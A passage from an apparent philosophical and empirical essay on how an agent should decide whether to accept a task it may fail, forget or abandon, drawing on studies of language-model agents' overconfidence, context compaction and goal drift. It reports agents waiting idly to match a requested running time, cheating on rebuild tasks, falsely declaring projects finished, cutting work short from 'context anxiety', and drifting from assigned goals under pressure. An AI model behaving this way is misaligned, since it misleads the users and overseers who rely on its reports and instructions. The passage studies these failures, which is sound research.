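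*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used longer jobs, 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro that require changes to several files of a real software project. Before the work began, a copy of the model estimated the chance that an agent built on the same model would succeed. The copy could read the project but not run or change any code. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked for forecasts based only on the task description, using two sets of command-line tasks, TBLite and Terminal-Bench 2.1. It compared GLM-5.2, a leading model with publicly available weights, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device.

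| Tasks | Model | Average stated chance | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 22% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 27% |
| TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% |
| TBLite | Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% |
| TBLite | Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 77% | 62% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tmax-9B | 56% | 32% |
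| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 63% | 22% |

All nine stated chances of success here are too high. Most are approximate, because they come from adding each model's reported overconfidence to its success rate. On the harder command-line tasks, the models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell.

Errors of this size can reverse a decision. If the professor's values applied to the SWE-bench tasks, accepting would be better than declining only when the probability of success was above 60%. GPT-5.2-Codex's average forecast of 70% would therefore favour accepting, but at its actual success rate of 35%, accepting would be worth only 3.5, compared with 6 for declining.

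A user who knows a model's record can correct for general optimism by lowering every forecast. It is harder to repair weak discrimination between tasks the model will complete and tasks it will fail. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the AUROC of forecasts made in advance was 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures are imprecise because the study used only 100 tasks. If we lowered forecasts this weak until they matched the record, most would end up close to the model's average success rate, and the agent would know little more about a particular task than its record already showed.

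Unlike the professor, a small model that can't solve a problem lacks the ability to succeed. Possibilists therefore have no objection to counting its likely failure, and Marušić's defence of optimism doesn't apply, because success isn't up to the model in the relevant way. But some failures are closer to the professor's case, where an agent could succeed but wouldn't. Suvarna and colleagues found that Tmax-9B solved 84% of the TBLite tasks at least once in 32 attempts, but an average of only 55% on a single attempt.

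### Learning from failure during a run

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from their results. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for a correct solution and charging $1 for a wrong one. Declining cost nothing, so the break-even probability of success was 50%. The researchers chose problems so that the model could solve half of them. On average, accepting every contract would earn nothing, while a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract offered. Earlier contracts and results stayed in the model's context, and the researchers instructed it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

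Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted fewer contracts as it went on, reached the ideal rate of about half by the fifth contract, and earned more, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and its profit stayed near zero. Every model kept predicting success more than half the time, although it had failed on half of the problems it was offered. The models that earned more did so mainly by accepting less often, and became only slightly better at picking out the contracts they could fulfil.

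Barkan and colleagues checked whether poor decision-making caused the losses. They found that the models' choices were approximately rational given their stated chances of success, with some aversion to risk, so the losses came mainly from the forecasts. But they had switched off the models' hidden reasoning for this experiment, because a model could otherwise have solved a problem before stating its chances. An agent may also recognise a limit on a task and carry on anyway, so *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) adds impossible and ambiguous tasks to existing tests.

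Getting further into a task doesn't reliably improve a model's forecasts either. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new forecast after every step of about 500 software repairs. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Models with hidden reasoning switched on did no better than the others.

In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, confidence fell instead. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its success rate of 27%. But it dropped more on tasks that ended in success (46 points on average) than on those that ended in failure (38 points), so the decline did not predict failure. The two studies' results may differ because Barkan and colleagues questioned the model that was doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues had a copy review the work so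 far.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports a similar weakness on long tasks. Halfway through, average confidence was 77% and the success rate was 31%. The researchers asked one of the models, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, for its confidence in three different ways, and each time its answers barely predicted success until the run was nearly over. By then, the agent has already done most of the work that an early warning could have avoided.

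### General difficulty and the model's own ability

An agent can forecast its own performance better than chance without any self-knowledge, because some tasks are hard for everyone. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models to say yes or no to whether they could solve problems from six sets, covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. They then compared pairs of models in which one said it could solve a problem and the other said it couldn't. After adjusting for overall ability, they found that the confident model was almost no more likely to get the problem right. A model's forecast predicted another model's performance about as well as its own.

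In an example from Suvarna and colleagues, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance of solving a task about authenticating users. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B never did. Asking several models for a second opinion may not help if they share this optimism. Before the work began, the three models in the study by Kaddour and colleagues made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

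Models sometimes underestimate themselves. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how well Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra could predict how long they would take over a task. Their forecasts were mostly too long, whereas people usually expect to finish sooner than they do. When the models estimated afterwards how long a run had taken, removing the time cues from the record made their errors about two to five times as large, which suggests that they had been relying on those cues. An agent can also make a statement about its own running time come true by waiting instead of working. When asked to work for a set period, GPT-6 Astra usually stopped close to the requested time, but in 14 of 158 reviewed runs it appeared to finish the work early and then wait.

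Training may improve forecasts more than experience within a run does. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at each step its chance of eventually completing the task. If c is the stated chance and Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the basic reward for the forecast is

r = 1 − (c − Y)².

When the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is

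1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²,

which is highest when c = p. An agent with a 30% chance that states 30% can expect a reward of 0.79, but only 0.43 if it states 90%.

Training on recorded runs raised the AUROC from near chance to 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85 in three simulated environments. Part of the gain came from using the number of steps taken and the length of the output, which predicted success about as well or better in two of the three. In a further experiment, training the agent on its own live runs in one environment reduced its average calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before.

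Hathidara also found that the trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but was much worse at telling a successful attempt from an unsuccessful one at the *same* task. An agent deciding whether to accept a task mainly needs the first skill, because it has no attempt to assess yet. It would need the second to know when to give up on a task it has started.

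## What should an agent do if it expects to forget?

Suppose two professors have each agreed to review a book, but neither will write the review. One will remember his promise but keep putting off the work. The other has a failing memory and will have forgotten his promise by next month. If the editor telephoned them both on the morning they were supposed to start, the forgetful professor would start writing, while the procrastinator would find another excuse.

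Most of the literature is about procrastinators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions other sources of failure, such as ignorance, but focuses on bad character because it seems to drive many of the disagreements between actualists and possibilists.

Forgetting weakens some arguments for possibilism. Possibilists complain that actualism rewards vice, but the forgetful professor isn't lazy and would gladly write the review if someone reminded him. He also isn't in bad faith when he predicts that he will forget. He can settle whether to write the review by asking whether it is worthwhile, but not whether he will remember to.

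Some cases fall in between. People often forget things because they don't care about them, and Daisy deliberately forgot a birthday party by taking a drug. We can blame these people for forgetting, much as we blame the procrastinator for not writing.

### Can a forgetful agent finish the task?

Possibilists say that an agent ought to do the best it can, so they have to decide whether the forgetful professor can write the review. He will still be physically able to type it. But someone who has forgotten the combination of a safe is also physically able to turn the dial to the right numbers, and we wouldn't normally say that she can open the safe.

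Zimmerman's possibilism counts only what an agent can intentionally do or attempt. If the professor will have no idea that there is a review to write, he can't intentionally write it. Accepting would then be worth 0 and declining 6, so a possibilist of this kind may agree with actualists that he should decline.

Whether this is right depends partly on what "can" means. In the first of Goldman's two senses, the professor can write the review if each step would be open to him once he had taken the steps before it. Next month he will be able to search his old email and, after finding the invitation, write the review. He could do both intentionally, although he would have no particular reason to search. So if the invitation is still in his inbox, even a possibilist who counts only intentional acts could tell him to accept. The argument for declining works only if the information is gone or he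 couldn't recognise it when he found it.

In Goldman's second sense, the reviewer can write the review only if wanting to write it now would result in his writing it. He already wants to and will still forget, so in this sense he can't write it, even if the invitation is in his inbox. The result would be different if wanting to write it would lead him to leave a reminder that worked.

### The absent-minded driver

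*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997), by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, introduced a forgetful agent whose problem is harder than the professor's. The agent is a man sitting in a bar late at night, planning his drive home along a motorway with two exits.

| What he does | Where he ends up | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the first exit | A dangerous area | 0 |
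| Passes the first exit and takes the second | Home | 4 |
| Passes both exits | A motel at the end of the road | 1 |

The exits look the same, and the driver knows that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed another. He therefore can't follow the plan "pass the first and take the second", because it requires him to act differently in two places that he can't tell apart. He gets 0 if he plans to leave at any exit he reaches, and 1 if he plans to drive past every exit.

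He can do better by leaving the choice to chance. Suppose he drives on at each exit with probability p. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The expected payoff has a slope of 4 − 6p, so it is greatest when p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. To continue with that probability, the driver could roll a die at each exit and leave only on a five or a six.

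The puzzle begins when he reaches an exit. If he follows his plan, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. Of every five exits he reaches over many trips, three are first exits, so he should think there is a 3/5 chance that he is now at the first one. Call this chance α. If he is at the first exit, driving on with probability p is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. Overall, it seems to be worth

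α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p).

This is greatest when p = (7α − 3)/(6α), which is 1/3 if α is 3/5. By this calculation, changing p from 2/3 to 1/3 raises the expected value from 1.6 to 1.8. So he seems to have a reason to abandon the plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he knew all along that he would reach an exit. But if he followed this reasoning at every exit, the expected value of the whole trip would fall from 4/3 to 1.

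Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the second calculation gives the driver too much control, because it assumes that changing his mind at the first exit also changes what he will do at the second. But he decides only about the exit in front of him, and he should treat his behaviour at the other as given.

Let q be the probability that he drives on at the other exit, and let p now apply only to this one. The chance that he is at the first exit is 1/(1 + q), and the chance that he is at the second is q/(1 + q). If he is at the first, driving on leads to the second exit, where he can expect 4 − 3q. So his choice is worth

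[p(4 − 3q) + q(4 − 3p)] / (1 + q) = [4q + (4 − 6q)p] / (1 + q).

When q = 2/3, the term containing p disappears, so every choice at this exit is equally good and he has no reason to depart from his plan. If q were lower than 2/3, he would do best to drive on for certain, and if it were higher, he would do best to leave. But he can't tell the exits apart, so he has to expect the same behaviour at both, and only q = 2/3 is consistent with that.

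Aumann, Hart and Perry's reply seems right. It also resembles actualism, since the driver takes what he does at the other exit as given when he decides what to do at this one. One might object that he reasons the same way at both exits, so he will reach the same conclusion at both. But if he is choosing for both, he should evaluate the whole trip, as he did in the bar, which gives 2/3 again.

If the driver can instead take a room at the bar, worth 2, the case becomes a choice about whether to accept a task. His best plan for the road is worth only 4/3, so he should take the room. Actualists can agree, at least if they go by what he can expect. A possibilist who counts anything the driver could physically do would tell him to drive past the first exit and take the second, since he can turn the wheel at either one. But he can't use this instruction because he won't know when to follow it. A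 possibilist who counts only intentional acts can tell him to take the room.

### Leaving a reminder

A note on the dashboard that reads "take the second exit" wouldn't help the driver, because he already knows to do that. He needs a record of how far he has come. Suppose he puts a coin in his empty cup holder when he passes an exit, and leaves at the next exit he reaches with a coin in the holder. If he forgets to put down the coin, he ends up at the motel. If the probability of forgetting is c, the plan is worth 4(1 − c) + c, or 4 − 3c, which is better than rolling a die as long as c is less than 8/9.

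The forgetful professor needs a reminder that there is a task at all. Suppose that

- w is his chance of finishing if he remembers,
- g is his chance of forgetting, and
- r is the chance that a reminder would bring him back to the task after he forgot.

If he never finishes when he forgets and nothing reminds him, his chance of finishing is

w[1 − g(1 − r)].

He has a 50% chance of forgetting and a 90% chance of finishing the review if he remembers, so without a reminder he has a 45% chance of writing it. Accepting is then worth 4.5, and he should decline. A reminder that works 80% of the time raises his chance of writing the review to 81%, so he should accept and leave the reminder. Even a reminder that works slightly more than a third of the time would be enough if it had no drawbacks.

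A possibilist who counts everything the professor could physically do as an option has trouble recommending the reminder if it takes any effort, because the best option is to write the review without one. Possibilists had the same difficulty with Odysseus's ropes, but their verdict is less plausible here. Odysseus could perhaps have resisted the Sirens by trying harder, but trying harder next month won't help a professor who has forgotten the review.

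The professor also has a better reason to follow his note than the addict had to follow his plan. Gustafsson objected that a plan gives an agent no reason to act against its later preferences, but the professor still wants to write the review, and the note gives him information he has lost. He should trust the note because he knew more when he wrote it. The note's accuracy is important because he may no longer be able to check it.

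### How language-model agents lose context

Language-model agents need both kinds of reminder once a task no longer fits in the context window. The software can supply them by replacing the history with a summary, which developers call compaction, or by passing written handover notes to a new session.

According to *Slipstream* (2026), compaction is now routine, and agent systems often trigger it well before the context window is full. They do this because models become less accurate as their context grows, even when it still contains all the relevant information. *Slipstream* cites reported drops in accuracy of between 13.9% and 85%, so a larger window doesn't fully solve the problem.

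In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single summary can disrupt a task. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three of its trial runs: 79 searches for information, 96 software repairs and 25 office tasks involving files and tools. They stopped a successful run after a quarter, half or three quarters of its steps and had one of twelve models summarize the history in about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary, with no more steps than the original run had left.

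On average, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks, ranging from 46% with summaries by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro to 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5. Part of the loss may come from the severe cut, the strict limit on steps, and ordinary variation, since an agent that has solved a task three times may still fail the fourth time.

On the search tasks, the success rate was 52.9% when the cut came a quarter of the way through and 34.6% when it came three quarters of the way through. On the software tasks, success rose as the cut came later. Chen and colleagues explain the difference by where each agent's progress is stored. A search agent's evidence is mostly in its context, whereas a coding agent can reread the files it has changed. To test this, they also ran the coding agent without any history or summary.

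| When the cut came | Original code, no summary | Partly finished code, no summary | Partly finished code and a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a quarter of the steps | 48.5% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| After half | 35.5% | 58.1% | 72.7% |
| After three quarters | 15.6% | 71.9% | 86.1% |

The partly finished code helped more than the summary at every stage. At the three-quarter mark, the code raised the success rate by 56 percentage points and the summary added another 14. At the one-quarter mark, the summary didn't help.

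If an agent uses the professor's break-even probability of 60%, it should decline a search when it expects a cut this severe late in the task, even if it would normally finish, but it should accept a software repair under the same conditions. It might also improve its chances on a search by saving its evidence to a file as it goes.

### What goes wrong in a summary

Chen and colleagues found that summaries cause failure in two main ways. If a summary leaves out something important, the agent often repeats work and runs out of steps. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) describes a similar problem in coding agents, which have to rediscover what they learned just before the summary. If the summary instead presents a guess as fact, the agent may act on it and stop too soon.

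The second kind of mistake is harder for the agent to notice. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that an agent reading a summary can't tell a plan it made earlier from a fact it learned from its environment. In a survey of 29 summary prompts from widely used systems, most asked for decisions and next steps, which may contribute to the problem. The paper proposes checking each summary entry against the outputs the agent received and deleting entries that contain only plans, decisions or interpretations.

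Training may help too. *CompactionRL* (2026) trains agents on runs that include writing a summary and continuing from it, and keeps the last few exchanges word for word. It finds that success depends on the quality of the summary. So an agent's record on short tasks, where it never needs a summary, may be a poor guide to how it will do on long ones.

### Rules that exist only in the conversation

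An agent can also finish a task after forgetting how it was supposed to do it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on long tasks such as replicating research papers and rebuilding programs from scratch. It varied how much text could build up before the software summarised it, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens (word fragments). The limit made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, scored 0.38 on replicating research papers with the lowest limit and about 0.60 with limits of 260,000 or more.

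The summaries were less reassuring than the scores. The instructions for rebuilding a program contained three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, the first summary left out about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth left out about two. Models differed greatly, with GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries leaving out an average of 2.73 rules and Claude Opus 4.6's only 0.51.

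Salle and colleagues found the same pattern in 44 real sessions between people and a coding agent. The summaries lost 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a requirement by looking at what it has built, but the files may not show that the user once said "don't touch the database" in the conversation.

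The cheating in these experiments began before the first summary, so lost rules didn't explain it. But an agent that has lost a rule can obey it only by accident. If breaking a rule would be as bad as the missing review that prevented a promotion, the break-even probability is again 92%. It now applies to the chance that the agent will finish the job *and* obey the rules. A record of finished tasks overstates this chance if nobody checked how the agent did them. So an agent may have good reason to accept a long job with no special rules and decline the same job when one forgotten rule could ruin it.

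The simplest remedy is to keep the instructions separate from the summary. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the software carried the original task over word for word, so the agents lost only their progress. This works for rules that the user gives at the start, but any given later also need to be added to the permanent instructions.

### Notes, progress files and fresh sessions

Some developers start a new session instead of summarising the old one. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* describes a harness (the software that runs a model as an agent) for tasks that take hours or days and need many context windows. An agent first divided the project into a list of tasks. In later sessions, agents worked on one feature at a time and left a progress file and a history of code changes for the next session.

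The design addressed two common failures, according to a summary of *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*. Agents tried to do too much at once and ran out of context, leaving the code broken and undocumented. Agents in later sessions saw the earlier progress and declared the whole project finished. Like the driver at an exit, they couldn't tell how far they had come. A list of what remains helps with this, as the coin does for the driver. An agent that expects fresh sessions should therefore prefer work it can divide into pieces small enough to finish and record before its context runs out.

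In a later post on harness design, Anthropic describes a reset as starting a fresh agent. If that is literally true, possibilists have no objection to planning around the next session's failures, because those are a different agent's failures. If the next session is the same agent without its memories, possibilists have to ask what it could still do intentionally. In both cases, the answer in practice depends on what the handover contains.

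Writing a good handover is difficult because, as Anthropic says about agent memory, the model has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, considered letting Claude Sonnet 4.5 manage its own memory. The model wrote notes without being asked, sometimes using more tokens on them than on the problem, but the notes could paraphrase the task and leave out important details. *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that performance fell when Cognition relied on these notes instead of its own summarising system.

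Another approach is to keep everything. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a full log stored outside the context window, from which the software can fetch earlier events, for example to reread the context before a particular action. But the agent may not use the log. Salle and colleagues tested a simpler version in which the software saved the full history to a file and the summary included the file's location. No model did better than with an ordinary summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

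One possible explanation is that agents often don't know what they are missing. The forgetful professor is in the same position if the invitation is in his inbox but he has no reason to look for it. An agent deciding whether to accept a task should therefore give less weight to a saved log than to a reminder that the software shows it at the right time.

### Stopping too early

An agent can also fail because it wrongly expects to run out of context. Cognition found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it believed its context window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Its estimates of how many tokens remained were very precise but consistently too low. Reminders at the start of the prompt weren't enough, so Cognition added them at the end too. It also gave the model a million-token window but capped use at 200,000 tokens, and with that change the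 model worked normally.

Anthropic saw the same behaviour, which developers call "context anxiety", and found that starting fresh sessions stopped it but summaries alone did not. The fresh sessions made runs slower and more complicated. With Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour largely disappeared, so Anthropic ran the whole job as one session with automatic summaries. These are developers' accounts of their own products and lack the controls of the experiments on summaries, but the two companies' observations are independent enough to make the problem credible.

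This is another forecast that can be self-fulfilling, so declining the task would be a mistake if a larger context window or a reminder would let the agent finish it. The forecast can also go out of date when the model changes. An agent running on Opus 4.5 that turned down long jobs because Sonnet 4.5 had abandoned them would be acting on a weakness it mostly no longer had.

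## What should an agent do if it expects its aims or habits to change?

A reminder helps the forgetful professor because he still wants to write the review, but an agent whose aims have changed may ignore it. In Ross's example, Sally is about to become such an agent, because Satanists will kidnap her and corrupt her good character through no fault of her own. In a version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nothing she intends now would ensure that she kills nobody in five years' time, although she will be able to refrain then.

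| When Sally forms her intention | What she can settle | Best of these |
|---|---|---|
| Today | One killing or two | One |
| In five years | No killings, one or two | None |

Securitism therefore implies that, as of today, Sally ought to kill exactly one person, but that when the day comes she ought to kill nobody, even though she will have learned nothing new that counts against killing.

The objection that securitism excuses a vice doesn't apply here, because Sally doesn't have one yet. But it is still hard to accept that an innocent woman has a duty to commit a murder that she will be able to avoid. Hybridism doesn't always help. On the single-obligation version, her moral duty is to kill nobody. But the dual version depends on what she would be obligated to do if she had always done her duty, and we can suppose that she has. In that case, both of her obligations today are to kill one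 person. The dual version can hold people to a higher standard than they can now meet only if their own wrongdoing reduced what they can now do.

### Ross's rule

Ross starts from the idea that an agent ought at all times to do the best it can do at that time, taking as given only what isn't up to it then. Securitists apply this idea to the present moment. Ross's rule applies it to every moment from now on, and complying at all of those moments is already the agent's obligation today. In plain words, an agent must do an act if there is some moment, now or later, at which

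- every one of the best options it can settle includes the act, and
- whether it does the act doesn't depend on anything it will intend after that moment.

Today, the best option Sally can settle includes killing one person. But whether she kills anyone depends on what she will intend on the day, so the rule doesn't yet require her either to kill or not to kill. On the day, no later intention matters, and the best option she can settle is to kill nobody. She must therefore kill nobody, and this is true now as well as in five years.

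The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reads the rule as requiring Sally, both today and on the day, to kill nobody. The earlier objection that today is one of the moments the rule covers seems to leave out the second condition. Even if Sally's intention today to kill one person leads her to do it, the killing still seems to depend on what she intends on the day, because she will be able to change her mind. If so, the second condition does what Ross wanted.

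A securitist can reply that nothing Sally does today would ensure that she kills nobody later, so saying she is now obligated to kill nobody concedes too much to possibilism. If a stranger were going to kill either one person or two, and Sally could affect only the number, she ought to make it one. Securitists think she should treat her own later conduct the same way.

The comparison with the stranger is good, but it supports a weaker conclusion than securitists draw. Sally ought to influence the stranger so that he kills only one person, but it doesn't follow that *he* ought to kill one. Similarly, she may have a duty today to form the intention that would lead to one death instead of two, without having a duty to kill. Ross's rule seems to allow this combination if forming an intention counts as an act. She should form the less harmful intention today but not carry it out in five years.

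### The young Russian

Sally can't do anything today to protect her victims, but most people who expect to change can do something in advance. In *Reasons and persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

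Signing is a form of precommitment, and the verdicts are the same as for Odysseus's ropes. If the Russian would keep the land unless he signed, actualists and securitists will tell him to sign. Possibilists can't require him to sign, because he will be able to give the land away freely when he inherits it.

White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, argues that imperfect agents have responsibilities of self-management, which seem to require them to take account of the ways they predictably go wrong. Someone might still object that a man who plans around his own future greed is avoiding responsibility for it, and White accepts that there is some truth in objections of this kind. The important distinction is between coping responsibly with an expected failure and evading responsibility for it. The Russian is clearly coping, because he accepts a restriction on himself so that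 the peasants get their land. He would be evading responsibility if he borrowed against the estate and spent the money on the grounds that he would never have given the land away.

### Is the later self another person?

The Russian asks his wife to treat the man he may become as somebody else, which is more than asking for help against temptation. If she does, she may have to think that the older man can't release her from her promise. Normally the person who receives a promise can release the one who made it, but on this view the person who received hers no longer exists.

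Parfit (1973) had already discussed the theory behind this request in *Later selves and moral principles*. He says most of us believe that any future person must be either us or someone else, and he compares this with the belief that a being either is or isn't a person. If being a person consists in having properties such as rationality, it can be a matter of degree, and so may our identity over time. The older Russian will share some of the young man's memories and fewer of his aims, and there may be nothing more to say about whether they are the same man.

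Whether the older man is the same person as the young man matters a great deal to possibilists, but actualists don't need to settle it. They can plan around the older man's greed either way, since he would keep the land in both cases. Possibilists plan around other people's failings but not around an agent's own. If the older man is literally someone else, the young man's best course of action ends when the older one takes over, so even a possibilist can tell the young man to sign.

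If identity is a matter of degree, possibilists would need to say how much change turns an agent's later act into someone else's, because an act either belongs to the best course the agent can perform or it doesn't. Any limit they chose would look arbitrary. They could avoid setting one by holding that the same living body is always the same agent, but then they would have to treat Sally's corruption as they treat the professor's laziness.

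Treating the later self as another person also creates a problem for the Russian himself. If the older man is someone else, the young man is giving away another person's inheritance. If he is the same man, his change of mind is his own, and it is unclear why his wife should ignore it. The young man's best answer is probably that the peasants have a claim to the land, so neither man's wishes should decide the matter. But that argument is about who deserves the land and would work just as well if his ideals never changed.

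### Corruption and correction

Parfit's example makes it easy to side with the young Russian, at least for readers who share his ideals. But the heir to a slave plantation might worry that he will later want to free the people enslaved there. He might sign a document that prevents him from doing so, and make his wife promise never to release him from it. By his own standards, he has the same reason to bind himself as the Russian, but it would be much better if he left himself free to change.

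We can't tell whether a change is an improvement from its source. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) points out that values may change gradually or abruptly, and because of outside forces or from within. A stranger's argument might correct the plantation heir's terrible mistake, while the Russian might grow greedy without any outside influence. A better test is whether the earlier self would accept the reason for the change. If the Russian discovered that a corrupt official would seize the land from the peasants, his younger self would want him to take this into account, but wouldn't want him to consider a new taste for expensive horses. The test isn't perfect, since the young plantation heir would reject the arguments that ought to persuade him.

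What the Russian should do depends heavily on how likely his change of mind is to be a correction. Suppose he will certainly change his mind, and let s be the chance that he will be right to do so. If his younger self is right, giving the land away is worth 10 and keeping it is worth 0. If his older self is right, giving it away is worth 0 and keeping it is worth 5.

- If he binds himself, he can expect 10(1 − s).
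- If he leaves himself free, he can expect 5s.

Binding himself is better as long as s is less than two thirds. If s is 0.4, binding himself is worth 6 and leaving himself free is worth 2. He could do better still if his wife could tell greed from good reasons and consented only when he had good reasons. He could then expect 10(1 − s) + 5s, which is 8. By making her promise to refuse whatever he says, he gives up the benefit of her judgement. That makes sense only if he thinks she would be easy to fool or that he is very unlikely to be wrong now.

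In other cases, neither the agent's current values nor his future ones are mistaken. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew discusses someone who is deciding whether to adopt a child or emigrate and predicts that the decision will change what he values. Pettigrew argues that he should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values and decide on behalf of all of them. According to LSE's *Dementia decision making and changing selves*, Parfit's view of persons partly inspired this proposal.

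Pettigrew's proposal seems a sensible approach to adoption, because a parent's values and a childless person's values both deserve respect. But it requires deciding how much weight each self gets. If the two Russians had equal and opposite preferences about the land, equal weights would produce a tie. And nobody should give any weight to the corrupted Sally's wish to kill. So the proposal helps only after we have decided that both selves' aims are acceptable.

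### Trading agents under pressure

A language-model agent's trained parameters normally stay the same while it works on a task, but the text in its context grows, and its behaviour can change as a result. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this in a simulated investment firm. They gave an agent an explicit goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and let it trade for several simulated quarters. The agent then received news articles and emails arguing for a competing goal, such as profit, but none directly told it to change.

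The experimenters measured the share of its available budget that the agent put into stocks that fitted its goal, and compared runs with and without pressure. If the share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the drift score was 0.2. They ran each test with 20 different random settings.

All four models drifted when the instructions merely stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to reduce emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make a profit. On the profit goal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9, higher than the two weaker models. Adding that this was the agent's only goal, and that it should ignore the other one, reduced drift sharply. So whether an agent would drift can depend on a couple of sentences in its instructions, just as whether the professor would write the review might depend on whether the editor called every week.

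A second test was closer to the problem of changing aims. The agent's real goal was to reduce emissions, but its instructions told it to pursue profit until the firm reached a certain target, then switch back and sell the high-emission stocks. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, and the longer it lasted, the more the agents drifted from the emissions goal afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, although in the hardest conditions it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held. Agents were generally worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

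### Habit or distance?

The instructions' distance back in the text doesn't alone explain the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, drift was much lower in almost every case. In another test, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with meaningless sentences. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that agents tend to continue whatever pattern of behaviour is in their context. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, so Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

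If they are right, drift is more like a habit than like forgetting. The agent keeps pursuing profit mainly because it has done so for thirty quarters, much as a professor might put off his review today mainly because he has put it off every other day this month.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading experiment with newer models. Their drift score reflects the agent's current investments, so an agent can recover from an earlier lapse. If A is the amount in stocks that fit the goal, M the amount in stocks that don't, and T the total budget, the score is

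0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M)/T.

An agent with 70% of its money in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3. Over 30 quarters of pressure, every newer model scored close to zero, while GPT-4o mini drifted.

Menon and colleagues next gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and had them carry on for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal on their own, continued the older model's drift. Versions with hidden reasoning resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. When the earlier record included a 32-quarter phase with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did.

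The failures in that last test are the most interesting for the debate about the professor. Most of the models correctly identified profit as the goal they were now supposed to pursue. They put each quarter's new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the environmental stocks they already held, although their instructions explicitly covered the whole budget. They had recovered completely in other tests. Like the professor, they could do the whole job and in some sense recognised what it was, but they did only part of it.

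A model's willingness to put developer-level instructions ahead of a user's didn't predict its resistance to drift. When a user message contradicted the original goal, Qwen3-235B followed the original goal more often than any model except GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1, yet it was among the worst at resisting inherited drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user, but they were more robust in other tests. So a short test of obedience before a task begins may not reliably predict how the agent will behave at the end.

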